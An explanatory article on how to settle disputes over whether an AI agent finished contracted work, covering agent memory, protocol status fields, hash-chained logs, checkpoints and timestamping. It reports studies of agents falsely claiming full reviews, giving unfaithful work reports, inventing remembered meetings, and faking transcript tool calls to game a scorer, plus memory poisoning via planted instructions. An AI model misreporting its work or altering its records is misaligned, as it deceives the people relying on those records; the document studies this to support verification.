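# Private agent memory and shared verifiable records: settling disputes over whether an AI agent completed a task

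## What is in dispute when two agents disagree about a finished task?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out work over many steps, calling software tools to do it. Agents acting for different people or companies can order work from one another. The client agent places the order, and the provider agent agrees to do the work. Each keeps its own record of the deal, and the two records may disagree. Deciding between them takes some cryptography, to show that nobody has altered a record, and a good deal of older practice from auditing and contract law, because an unaltered record can still be wrong.

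Suppose a client agent orders translations of 40 product pages from a provider agent for $200, due at 17:00. The provider's record shows 40 pages delivered at 16:52. The client's record shows 38 pages received at 17:06. The company behind the client agent refuses to pay, and the company behind the provider agent wants the $200.

Deals like this were still rare in mid-2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, found that organisations seldom connected separate agents by design. One of their closest examples is Pactum, whose agents negotiate on Walmart's behalf, but with human suppliers. Payment firms are already preparing for more such deals. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

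### Where each agent's record lives

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as uploading a file, and feeds the results back to the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also records what happened during the run. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its machines.

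An agent's record can sit in several places. The context is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment, consisting of its instructions, the messages so far and recent tool output. Stored notes are files or database entries that the agent saves and reads back later, often as summaries. The harness log is a running list of messages, tool calls and results. The location of a line such as "40 pages delivered at 16:52" matters because in the log it may come from code that ran when an upload finished, while in the notes it may be only a sentence the model wrote about its own work. All of these are still local records, which means that only one party writes them and can change them.

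Agents' local records readily conflict in experiments. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each in its own isolated container with private files. Nothing in the message protocol reconciled what two agents believed or filed. A fact could appear in their conversation but never reach the matching field in either side's record. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its own lead agent found no approval where it belonged. The researchers found no case of an agent checking a counterpart's factual claim against a source. Some agents avoided a mismatch by confirming the terms line by line with the other side before filing. Much of the tagging was automatic, and the study supports conclusions about which failures occur,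 but not how often.

### Five claims in one dispute

"The task is finished" combines five claims: what the two sides agreed, who had authority to agree it, what each side sent and received, when they did so, and whether the work met the specification. Some can be true when others are false. For example, a provider can deliver all 40 pages on time but in bad Spanish. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has named the policy it refers to, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. These details differ among the five claims.

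The terms of the task have to be settled first, because the rest of the dispute depends on them. The evidence for them is the text of the offer and an acceptance that identifies that exact text. Offers change during a negotiation, so "yes, go ahead" could refer to the version with 40 pages or to an earlier one with 38. The accepting agent can remove this ambiguity by quoting the offer's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text. In practice, any change to the text changes the hash, so raising the price from $200 to $210 produces a different hash, and the one quoted in the acceptance matches only one version of the offer.

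Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) require this kind of exact reference in *From Conversations to Commitments*. In their example, an airline books disrupted passengers into three hotels, and a compliance check on an early offer and an acceptance of revised terms can both exist with nothing to connect them. They also warn that two parties may read identical records differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a "deadline" field, which two organisations may both fill in but understand differently. The best evidence of what such a field means is a definition that both sides adopted beforehand, and without one, somebody has to interpret it.

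Even if an agreement is clear, the agents may not have had authority to make it. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the client agent signs its acceptance, the provider can later show that the acceptance came from the client's key. Eberhardt and Habiba note that a verified signature does not establish that the account holder may bind an organisation, so the provider cannot use the signature to show that the client's operator allowed the purchase. A grant of authority that the operator issued before the deal, covering this amount and this supplier, is better evidence.

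Reid and colleagues describe how easily an agent can close a deal that exceeds its authority. A company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier could not have known that the limit had changed. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), a template that the UN's trade-law commission drew up for national statutes, gives the supplier some protection. Between sender and recipient, a message counts as the sender's if it came from a system that the sender, or someone acting for it, had programmed to operate automatically, so the operator of a client agent could not disown an order merely because no human typed it.

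The two agents also disagree about whether 40 pages were delivered or 38. The provider's harness may have logged 40 uploads although two failed, two files may have gone missing on the way, or all 40 may have arrived and the client agent miscounted. Comparing hashes file by file would identify the two pages in question but not what happened to them. The parties need statements from whoever handled the files to establish that. An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something is so, such as a hosting company's statement that its server was running all afternoon. A receipt is an attestation that a particular message, action or delivery arrived or took place. If the client's file server had signed "received 40 files with these hashes", the client could hardly maintain that it got 38. *Notarized Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents in general by having the service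 that receives an agent's action sign for it, so that the agent's trail carries signatures from parties it does not control.

The wording of a receipt matters. Under UNCITRAL's proposed rules, an acknowledgement creates a presumption that the message arrived, but not that the content received matches the content sent. A bare "delivery received" would not settle the dispute over 40 and 38.

Both times may be right. UNCITRAL treats dispatch and receipt as separate moments. By default, a message is dispatched when it enters a system outside the sender's control, and received when it enters the system the recipient has designated for such messages. Files that left the provider at 16:52 and reached the client's designated inbox at 17:06 would fit both records. Whether they were late depends on whether "due at 17:00" referred to dispatch or receipt, which the parties are free to choose in their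 agreement. The files may instead have reached the inbox at 16:53 and stayed there until the client agent opened them at 17:06. Under the default rule, they would then have been on time by either measure. Because each operator controls its own clock, the useful evidence is a timestamp taken at the right point on the route by a machine that neither side runs.

Judging whether the translations are good requires the pages themselves and a standard to compare them with. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how hard and costly it is to check the outcome, and by how far success is a matter of preference. In a translation order, a script can count the pages and confirm that every product code survived, but a competent reader has to judge whether the Spanish sounds natural. Tomašev and colleagues accept that tasks involving this kind of judgment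 can lead to disagreement even with precise rubrics.

A signed approval does not replace that judgement. In *SoK*, a survey of agent marketplaces, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) discuss escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until someone meets a stated condition. They point out that an escrow can work correctly and still release the money on an authorised approval that provides little evidence about the work. Deciding who should give the approval is a separate problem that better record-keeping cannot solve.

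### An unaltered record can be false or incomplete

Hashes and signatures protect only a record's integrity, which means that nobody has changed it since its author wrote it. An intact record can still be false, if events didn't happen as it describes them, or incomplete, if it leaves out a relevant event.

Suppose the provider's harness logs "40 pages delivered" when it sent 38, and signs the entry. The signature verifies and identifies the signer, even though the entry is false. Dai and colleagues point out that any hash or signature a harness computes over its own log shows that the log has not changed since, but not whether its content was true.

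*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reaches the same result for records of decisions. It defines a set of mechanical checks for such records, and a false record passes all of them, so finding out whether a record is true takes something outside it. The paper also separates the truth of a record from the merits of the decision it describes, which bears directly on the quality of the translations. A client's note reading "rejected, poor quality" may accurately record a rejection that no fair reader would support.

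A signature is useful even when the signed statement may be false. Reid and colleagues write that signing a log "does not prove the action happened", but does record the signer's commitment to the log's accuracy. A provider that signed for 40 pages will find it hard to deny having made the statement, and if the statement is false, the client knows who is responsible for it.

Completeness is harder to establish, because an unrecorded event leaves no visible gap. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent sends email through a gateway that keeps its own log. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains the hash of the one before), and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, while the gateway's log lists four. Nothing in the agent's log would have revealed the fourth. The gateway's log does not establish who sent it, since a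 person might have used the same account, so Zhao leaves that email "undecidable" until another record shows the sender. The auditing standard ISA 315 likewise separates occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness.

In the translation dispute, the client therefore has a harder claim to prove than the provider. The provider needs only one good receipt to show that page 12 arrived. The client says only 38 pages arrived, so it has to show that two did not. A log that the client alone writes cannot establish this, however well the client has sealed it. The client would need a record that was certain to include the missing pages if they had arrived. If no such record exists, or someone has lost it, the finding should be that nobody can tell whether the pages arrived, not that the provider failed to deliver them.

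### Where an operator's reach ends

How much of this machinery a deployment needs depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least amount of shared governance that binds any two agents in them.

In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent. Its staff can settle the dispute by reading both harness logs, comparing the files on both machines and repeating the transfer. The missing pages are a fault to repair, and the $200 either moves between internal budgets or stays where it is.

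Several organisations may instead place their agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace or a standing supply agreement, under rules they have all accepted. Each organisation governs only its own agents. The rules can define words like "delivery", require a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and set out how to resolve disputes. Reid and colleagues suggest a dispute clause as one control because, without one, each side can keep insisting that its own agent acted correctly, which stalls recovery.

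Strangers who meet on open infrastructure have no agreed rules. The client agent may have found the provider in a public registry and may not know who operates it, so it is safest to assume that the other side could be hostile. Sun and colleagues describe a common substitute for shared rules, in which the client locks its payment in escrow and the provider submits the work. An evaluator (an agent, person or program with authority to judge the work) then compares it with the requirements, and the escrow releases the payment if the evaluator approves. A registry entry may show which identity the provider uses without showing that it can translate.

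A dispute is harder to settle when the two agents belong to different organisations. The client's operator can read its own agent's context, search the log, halt the run and overrule the agent's conclusion that only 38 pages came, because it controls the machine the agent runs on and the credentials it uses. It has no such control over the provider's machines. Each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stay separate unless somebody connects them, which Reid and colleagues call "cross-organisational opacity". The provider may volunteer its log, but the client receives only the copy the provider chose to produce.

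Each operator can overrule only its own agent. The client's operator can instruct its agent to accept 40 pages or 38, but neither instruction changes the provider's record or obliges the provider to accept less money. Neither side can take back on its own what it has already handed over, whether that is the $200 or a file of unpublished product descriptions. It must rely on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which are far slower than the agents that made the deal. The only evidence each side can consult immediately, without asking anyone, is its own agent's memory.

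## What can an agent's own memory establish?

One agent's record of the translation order shows 40 pages at 16:52, and the other's shows 38 pages at 17:06. Records made in good faith can easily conflict, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence that either agent is lying.

### How honest records come to differ

Each harness logs only what reaches its own machine. The provider's harness can record that an upload finished and the client's can record that a file appeared, but neither records what happens in between. Many agents delegate work through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard Google published in 2025, which by design further limits what the client can see. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, that the client has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client sees a description of the agent,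 a task number and the states the task passes through.

Messages also arrive late or go missing. A sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether its file or the reply was lost, so it usually sends the file again. Suppose the provider's harness sends page 12, waits 30 seconds, sends it again, and then receives both confirmations. If the same thing happens with one more page, a harness that counts confirmations will reach 40 and stop after sending only 38 different pages. The client's inbox discards repeats and counts 38. Each program has accurately reported what it received. A2A's rules for notifications allow for such repeats. According to Ghumare, the sending agent should give up on a request after 10 to 30 seconds and retry, and the receiver should expect duplicates. Numbering the pages and counting the different numbers would fix the miscount, but no number of further acknowledgements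 can make both sides certain that the last one arrived.

The times in the two logs come from two clocks, which may disagree. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a way to order events without relying on any clock. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier on the same machine, if it sent a message that the other received, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and no one can tell from the messages which came first.

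Suppose the provider sent its last page at 16:52 and got the client's confirmation of that page at 16:54, both by the provider's clock. The client must have received the page between those two events, even though its log says 17:06. If both logs are honest, the client's clock was running 12 to 14 minutes ahead of the provider's. This ordering does not show which clock was right, so it cannot establish whether the page met the 17:00 deadline. It also cannot settle a dispute in which the client sent a cancellation while the last page was on its way. Each side sent its message before receiving the other's, so the two messages are concurrent, and the parties need a rule in their agreement for which one prevails.

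Long jobs produce more text than a model can hold in its context, so harnesses condense the older part. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that prompts the agent to save important information before the context is compressed. The agent has to decide what is important before anyone knows there will be a dispute. It may keep a note reading "40 pages, $200" but lose the client's later message withdrawing two of the pages.

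Finally, the two agents may have understood the order differently. Suppose the client's catalogue has 40 product entries, two of which are larger sizes of other listed products and share their text. The provider fills all 40 entries and counts 40 pages, but the client counts 38 different translations. Both counts are right, and even perfect logs would only help the parties see that they meant different things by "page".

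### What "completed" means in A2A

The "completed" status that A2A can give a task is the provider's own statement about its own work, so it does not settle whether the task was done. In the sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the provider's software runs the agent, sends the client the result, and then sends the status "completed" with the text "Done!". The client does not examine anything between those last two steps.

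The protocol doesn't offer the client a matching statement. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the current version of the interface, lists eleven operations. A client can send messages, look up tasks, follow their progress, cancel them and manage notifications, but no operation lets it record that it has accepted or rejected finished work. The client also can't object within the task, because "completed" is a final state and the protocol answers any further message to that task with an error. It has to open a new task to object.

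The status also carries a time, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page defines as when the status was recorded. If the client agent's memory contains "completed, 16:52", that is good evidence that the provider declared the work finished and put that time on the declaration. How likely the declaration is to be true depends on how accurately agents describe their own work, which several research groups measured in 2026.

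### How often claims of finished work are false

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their runs. In each of the five scenarios in its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), checks the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure (100), decides whether payment software is ready for release (221), vets a set of mathematical proofs (240), or turns a software team's backlog into a plan (519). It is also asked to state how it scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Each collection fits inside the context window of every proprietary model tested, so those agents had room for all the files.

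Of the twelve models tested, eight ran in their vendors' own command-line harnesses, and the other four, which have downloadable weights, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. This test is generous because an agent could get credit for a file after reading only the top of it. Files opened by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, also counted. If a run missed any files, another model compared the agent's report with the list of opened files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a full review. When the researchers repeated this judgement eight times per run, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1%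 of cases.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Some misleading reports contained no false sentence. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had left 85 of them unread.

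The false claims concealed real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

### How much a claim of completion is worth

The more useful figure for settling a dispute is the chance that a claim of full review is true. Based on the table, at most 47% of these claims were true. If all 366 agents that opened every file also said so, there were 366 true claims and 409 false ones, or 775 in total. If only some of the 366 said so, the share was lower. For example, if 300 did, it was 300 out of 709, or 42%.

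The 47% depends on the generous definition of an opened file. Agents read every line that the researchers could track in only 19.3% of runs, about 220. If "I read everything" has to mean every line, at most 220 claims were true and at least 409 were false, which lowers the ceiling to 35%. The 47% also pools twelve models that behaved differently. The same calculation for each model gives a ceiling of 55% for Claude Fable 5 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok-4.6 reaches 69%, but mostly because it made few explicit claims, leaving the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs.

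Other tasks will give other figures, because the value of a claim depends heavily on how often agents finish that kind of work. Let *p* be the share of jobs that agents complete, *c* the share of completed jobs that they report as complete, and *f* the share of incomplete jobs that they falsely report as complete. Then the share of completion claims that are true is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

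In OverclaimBench, *p* was 0.321 and *f* was 0.528. Setting *c* to 1, its highest possible value, gives 0.47 again. If agents completed an easier task 95% of the time and *f* stayed the same, this ceiling would rise to 0.97. Agents that failed would be just as likely to claim success, but far fewer would fail.

A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues shows this. They ran six of the models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents raised complete reviews from 258 to 405 and cut false claims from 207 to 98, so the highest share of claims that could be true rose from 55% to 81%. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. The claims were more reliable because the agents did more of the work, even though they were no more open about what they had left undone.

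Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their scenarios demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so ordinary jobs should usually give better figures than 47%. But a client is more likely to complain when something is missing, so *p* is probably lower among disputed orders than among all orders. A provider's report of "completed" therefore deserves less trust in a dispute than the provider's usual record would suggest.

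### Reports on real work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which coding agents described what they had done. The reports came from a random sample of 500 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second checked the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

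This figure is not comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which covers only incomplete reviews. Yang and colleagues counted any faulty claim about the work, however small. They also left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share could be higher. The developers all chose to publish their logs, and most companies' private projects may look different.

The same researchers examined 339 other claims that agents conceded were wrong after a developer challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing much of the work properly. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. A translation provider could make the same mistake by uploading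 40 good pages to the folder for last month's order. Its log would show 40 successful uploads, which a quick reader would mistake for the delivery.

Logs often contain enough information to expose an inaccurate report. Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that checks each claim in an agent's report against the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. These scores cover only claims that human annotators could settle from the records, so they overstate how well the method would do on everything an agent writes. Still, an operator who wants to know what its agent did should read the log before the agent's summary.

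### When the log is wrong as well

Comparing a report with a log only helps if the log is right. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on websites that sometimes misinformed them. They built 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites and ran each task twice, once on the normal site and once with an obstacle that a competent user could get around. They looked at what the website had stored and ignored what the agents said at the end.

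In one group of obstacles, the site returned a success message but saved nothing. Six agents encountered these forged messages in 504 runs and failed in 70% of them, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the agent. In one task, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a purchase. It submitted the return, received the forged confirmation and declared itself finished at the fifth step without looking at the order again. Its log would have accurately recorded the request it sent and the message it received, but the site had no return on file.

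Across all the kinds of obstacle, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. These rates are a poor guide to normal browsing, since the researchers designed the obstacles to cause trouble and the agents also failed many of the tasks on the unaltered sites. The obstacles affected people less, lowering their first-attempt success rate by 10.0 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average drop of 22.9 points for the six agents on the full set. Yin and colleagues suggest that these agents reread the relevant page before declaring the job done. This would also improve the record, because a log entry showing that the agent reopened the order page and found the return listed there is stronger evidence than the confirmation message.

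An agent's memory can also omit something the agent achieved. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed 20 models in simulated houses and gave them jobs such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only camera images and had to end each job with a report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each achieved the required result in about 40% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. Some agents finished the job, failed to recognise this and carried on until they ran out of steps. The lack of a "completed" entry in a provider agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the work is unfinished.

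### Events that never happened

The errors described so far start from something real, such as a file that the agent did open or a message that did arrive. Agents have also recorded events that had no basis. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later wrote that it had signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the family in The Simpsons.

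The next day, Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, who supposedly explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never took place either. In a dispute, this second invention is more troubling because a false entry in stored notes looks like any other entry, and the agent may rely on it weeks later with nobody around to object. People can correct a false remark in a chat immediately, as happened with the one about Sarah. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old, and a single episode doesn't show how often such things happen.

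*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar gap between an agent's report and the facts, and shows how such a report can spread. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to provoke mistakes in agents that had email, chat and long-term memory. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset its own mail program and said the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

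Ash then posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, the researchers heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". By then two agents had recorded a deletion that never happened. An outsider might have taken the second record as confirmation of the first, although the second agent had probably just read Ash's post. Whether two records count as separate pieces of evidence depends on how each author learned of the event.

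### Tampering with stored memory

People and agents can also falsify a memory deliberately. The operator can do this most easily, by editing the files, but the agent often can too. In OpenClaw, as Shapira and colleagues describe it, the agent can rewrite its long-term memory, its daily logs and even its operating instructions. An outsider with no access to the machine may also get the agent to save something false, by planting instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* tried attacks of this kind. A note planted this way looks like the agent's own work, so the operator may defend it in good faith.

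Harness logs are a little safer than notes, since the model does not normally write them, but agents have tampered with them too. Smyth and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This was one unusual incident, but the agents had a reason to make their transcripts look good, and so does a provider that knows its payment depends on its log.

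### What local memory is good for

The weaknesses of an agent's memory matter most when a party relies on its own agent's record to support its claim. The record can still be quite useful in a dispute in other ways.

A statement that hurts the side making it is more believable than one that helps. If the provider's notes read "pages 12 and 31 failed, retry later", the client hardly needs more evidence that those pages weren't completed. OverclaimBench contains such admissions. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read only 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap. The transcript shows that it did open all 74.

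Admissions that an agent makes under pressure deserve more caution, because agents tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too willing to give in to customers. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher accused Ash of breaching his privacy, received an apology, and then persuaded it to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. A client agent could similarly press a provider agent into "conceding" two missing pages. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had taken back when challenged, and for 56 of them the records were insufficient to establish what had happened. The most reliable admissions are therefore those the agent wrote down before the dispute began.

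Memory can also lead to better evidence held elsewhere. An investigator can use the task numbers, file names, server addresses and confirmation codes in an agent's log to work out whom to ask. In the case of the service that was supposedly "deployed and healthy", the health report included the software version it applied to, which revealed the error. In the translation dispute, the provider's log might contain a confirmation code from the company that hosts the client's inbox. The code proves little by itself, since the provider could have made it up. But the hosting company can look it up in its own records, and if it finds an upload of page 12 at 16:51, nobody has to rely on the provider's log to confirm the upload.

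Comparing records can also expose contradictions and narrow a dispute. Both sides agree that 38 pages arrived, so only two are in dispute. If the client says that page 39 never came, but its own log shows its agent quoting from that page, the log contradicts the client's claim. Contradictions can also appear within a single agent's answers. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent for every email received in a twelve-hour period and got six. When he asked it to check again, it found 18. Consistency is much weaker evidence than inconsistency, because a party that writes its whole record can make the parts agree.

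Much work doesn't justify this effort. At $200 for 40 pages, each page costs $5. If 3% of completion claims on such easy work are false, as in the 95% example above, taking the provider agent's word costs the client about 15 cents a page on average, far less than paying a bilingual reader to check each one. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, the agent spent a median of 5.57 minutes and an average of 12.71 minutes clearing up a false claim, which most businesses could accept. Checking is worthwhile when an error would be expensive. If one page carries a safety warning for a chainsaw, a bad translation could cost far more than $5, so the client should have someone read that page whatever the agent's memory contains.

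## What do signatures and hash chains prove about an agent's log?

An operator can change its agent's log after the fact, and some agents can change their own logs. The usual defence is to sign the entries and link them with hashes. Whether this exposes a change depends mostly on whether someone outside the operator's control holds a copy of the latest hash.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the provider's harness kept a truthful log of the translation job, with three entries. In a hash chain, each hash covers the text of its own entry and the hash before it:

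*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64 characters, but the table uses made-up four-character hashes.

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 14:00, accepted order: 40 pages, $200, due 17:00 | *h*₁ = 7c1e |
| *e*₂ | 16:52, uploaded 38 pages; pages 12 and 31 failed | *h*₂ = a94b |
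| *e*₃ | 17:10, client reports pages 12 and 31 missing | *h*₃ = 03df |

The harness signs each hash with the provider's key. Since *h*₃ depends on *h*₂, which depends on *h*₁, the signature on *h*₃ covers the whole log.

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "uploaded 40 pages". Anyone who recomputes its hash gets a new value, say 5d20, but the log has a94b. If the person also replaces a94b with 5d20 in the log, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the harness computed *h*₃ from a94b. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling which tools an agent may use. That system also numbers the log entries in order, so its checker can report the location of the first fault and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an altered entry.

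This catches tampering by an intruder or employee who can access the log file but not the signing key. But the provider has the key, and anyone can run the hash function, so the provider can change entry 2, recompute *h*₂ and *h*₃, sign them, and produce a valid chain.

The provider can be caught only if someone else kept a copy of the original *h*₃, called a checkpoint. If the provider sent 03df to the client at 17:11, and the third entry now has a different hash, the log has changed since then. The checkpoint doesn't reveal the entries' contents, so the provider can share it without showing the client its log. But the checkpoint has to be kept outside the provider's control. *aiAuthZ* suggests using storage that can't be overwritten, or a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers must still trust the operator if an append-only log is in the operator's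 own domain.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the provider handed it over. If the two companies exchange checkpoints at midnight, the provider has about seven hours to alter what its harness wrote at 16:52. A mismatch shows that something changed, but it can't restore the old text, and a damaged disk could also cause one. Checking a long chain is slow because the checker has to recompute the hash of every entry. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead, which lets an auditor check one entry against a checkpoint without reading the rest.

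### Missing entries and double versions

The provider might instead delete entry 3, so that the client seems never to have complained. The first two entries would still form a valid chain. Farley (2026), who proposes a format for agent logs in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the entry an operator wants to hide is usually the latest one. A checkpoint of *h*₃ reveals the deletion, since nothing in the shortened log produces 03df. Farley also wants the checkpoint to state the number of entries, and warns against storing it with the log, where whoever deletes the entries can delete it too.

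The provider could also keep two logs, showing the one with 38 uploads to the client and one with 40 to the marketplace that holds the $200, and giving each a matching checkpoint. Each log would pass its check, so neither party would notice the difference unless they compared checkpoints. Comparing them would reveal two different hashes for entry 2 of the same log, both signed by the provider. That is strong evidence of cheating, because only the holder of the provider's key could have signed both. Farley's format leaves it to others to arrange the comparison.

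Finally, the harness may never have logged the two failed uploads. In that case, no earlier version of the log would show them, however promptly the provider shared its checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that chains agent logs and anchors them on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### Timestamps and backdating

The times in the provider's log don't protect against a rewrite, because whoever rewrites an entry can also change its time. In the simplest workable scheme in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), a document's author sends its hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back, without ever seeing the document. An internet specification, RFC 3161, now defines signed tokens of this kind.

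A token for *h*₂ dated 16:53 shows that entry 2 existed by then, in exactly that wording. If the provider rewrites the entry on Friday and asks for a new token, that one will carry Friday's date.

The service could still lie about the date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta had it include details of the previous request in every certificate, an early form of the chains in today's logs. To backdate a document from Friday to Monday, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other customers have held since Monday. It can't postdate a document either, because the certificate would need details of requests that nobody has made yet. Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer in line for theirs, then the one after that. By their analysis, the service could then cheat only by faking a chain of customers long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.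 Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme that allows backdating, and warned that secure algorithms do not guarantee a secure protocol.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which *k* people from a public directory must sign and date the hash. If a fraction *ε* of the people in the directory would sign a false date, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ hashes to find one that selects only those people. If one person in ten would do so and ten must sign, the forger needs about ten billion attempts.

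Even an honest timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. The document may be much older, so Haber and Stornetta recommend treating a timestamp only as evidence that nobody backdated it. A 16:53 timestamp on the Spanish text of page 12 shows that the translation existed before the deadline, but not that the provider sent it anywhere.

Timestamps also do little to stop a provider that plans ahead. At 16:53 it could obtain tokens for two versions of entry 2, one with 38 uploads and one with 40, and decide later which to present. It could also cut off entry 3 and present a token for *h*₂ that was issued on time. A checkpoint that the client holds is harder to get around, because the provider has to choose one version when it hands the checkpoint over.

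| What the provider did | Chain and signatures alone | With a checkpoint the client holds | With timestamp tokens the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry 2 only | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Rewrote and re-signed the chain | Hidden | Exposed if the checkpoint came before the change | Exposed if the agreement required prompt timestamps and the provider had not stamped the new version in advance |
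| Cut off entry 3 | Hidden | Exposed if the checkpoint covers entry 3 | Hidden |
| Showed two parties different versions | Hidden | Exposed if the two parties compare checkpoints | Hidden |
| Never entered the event | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### Stolen keys

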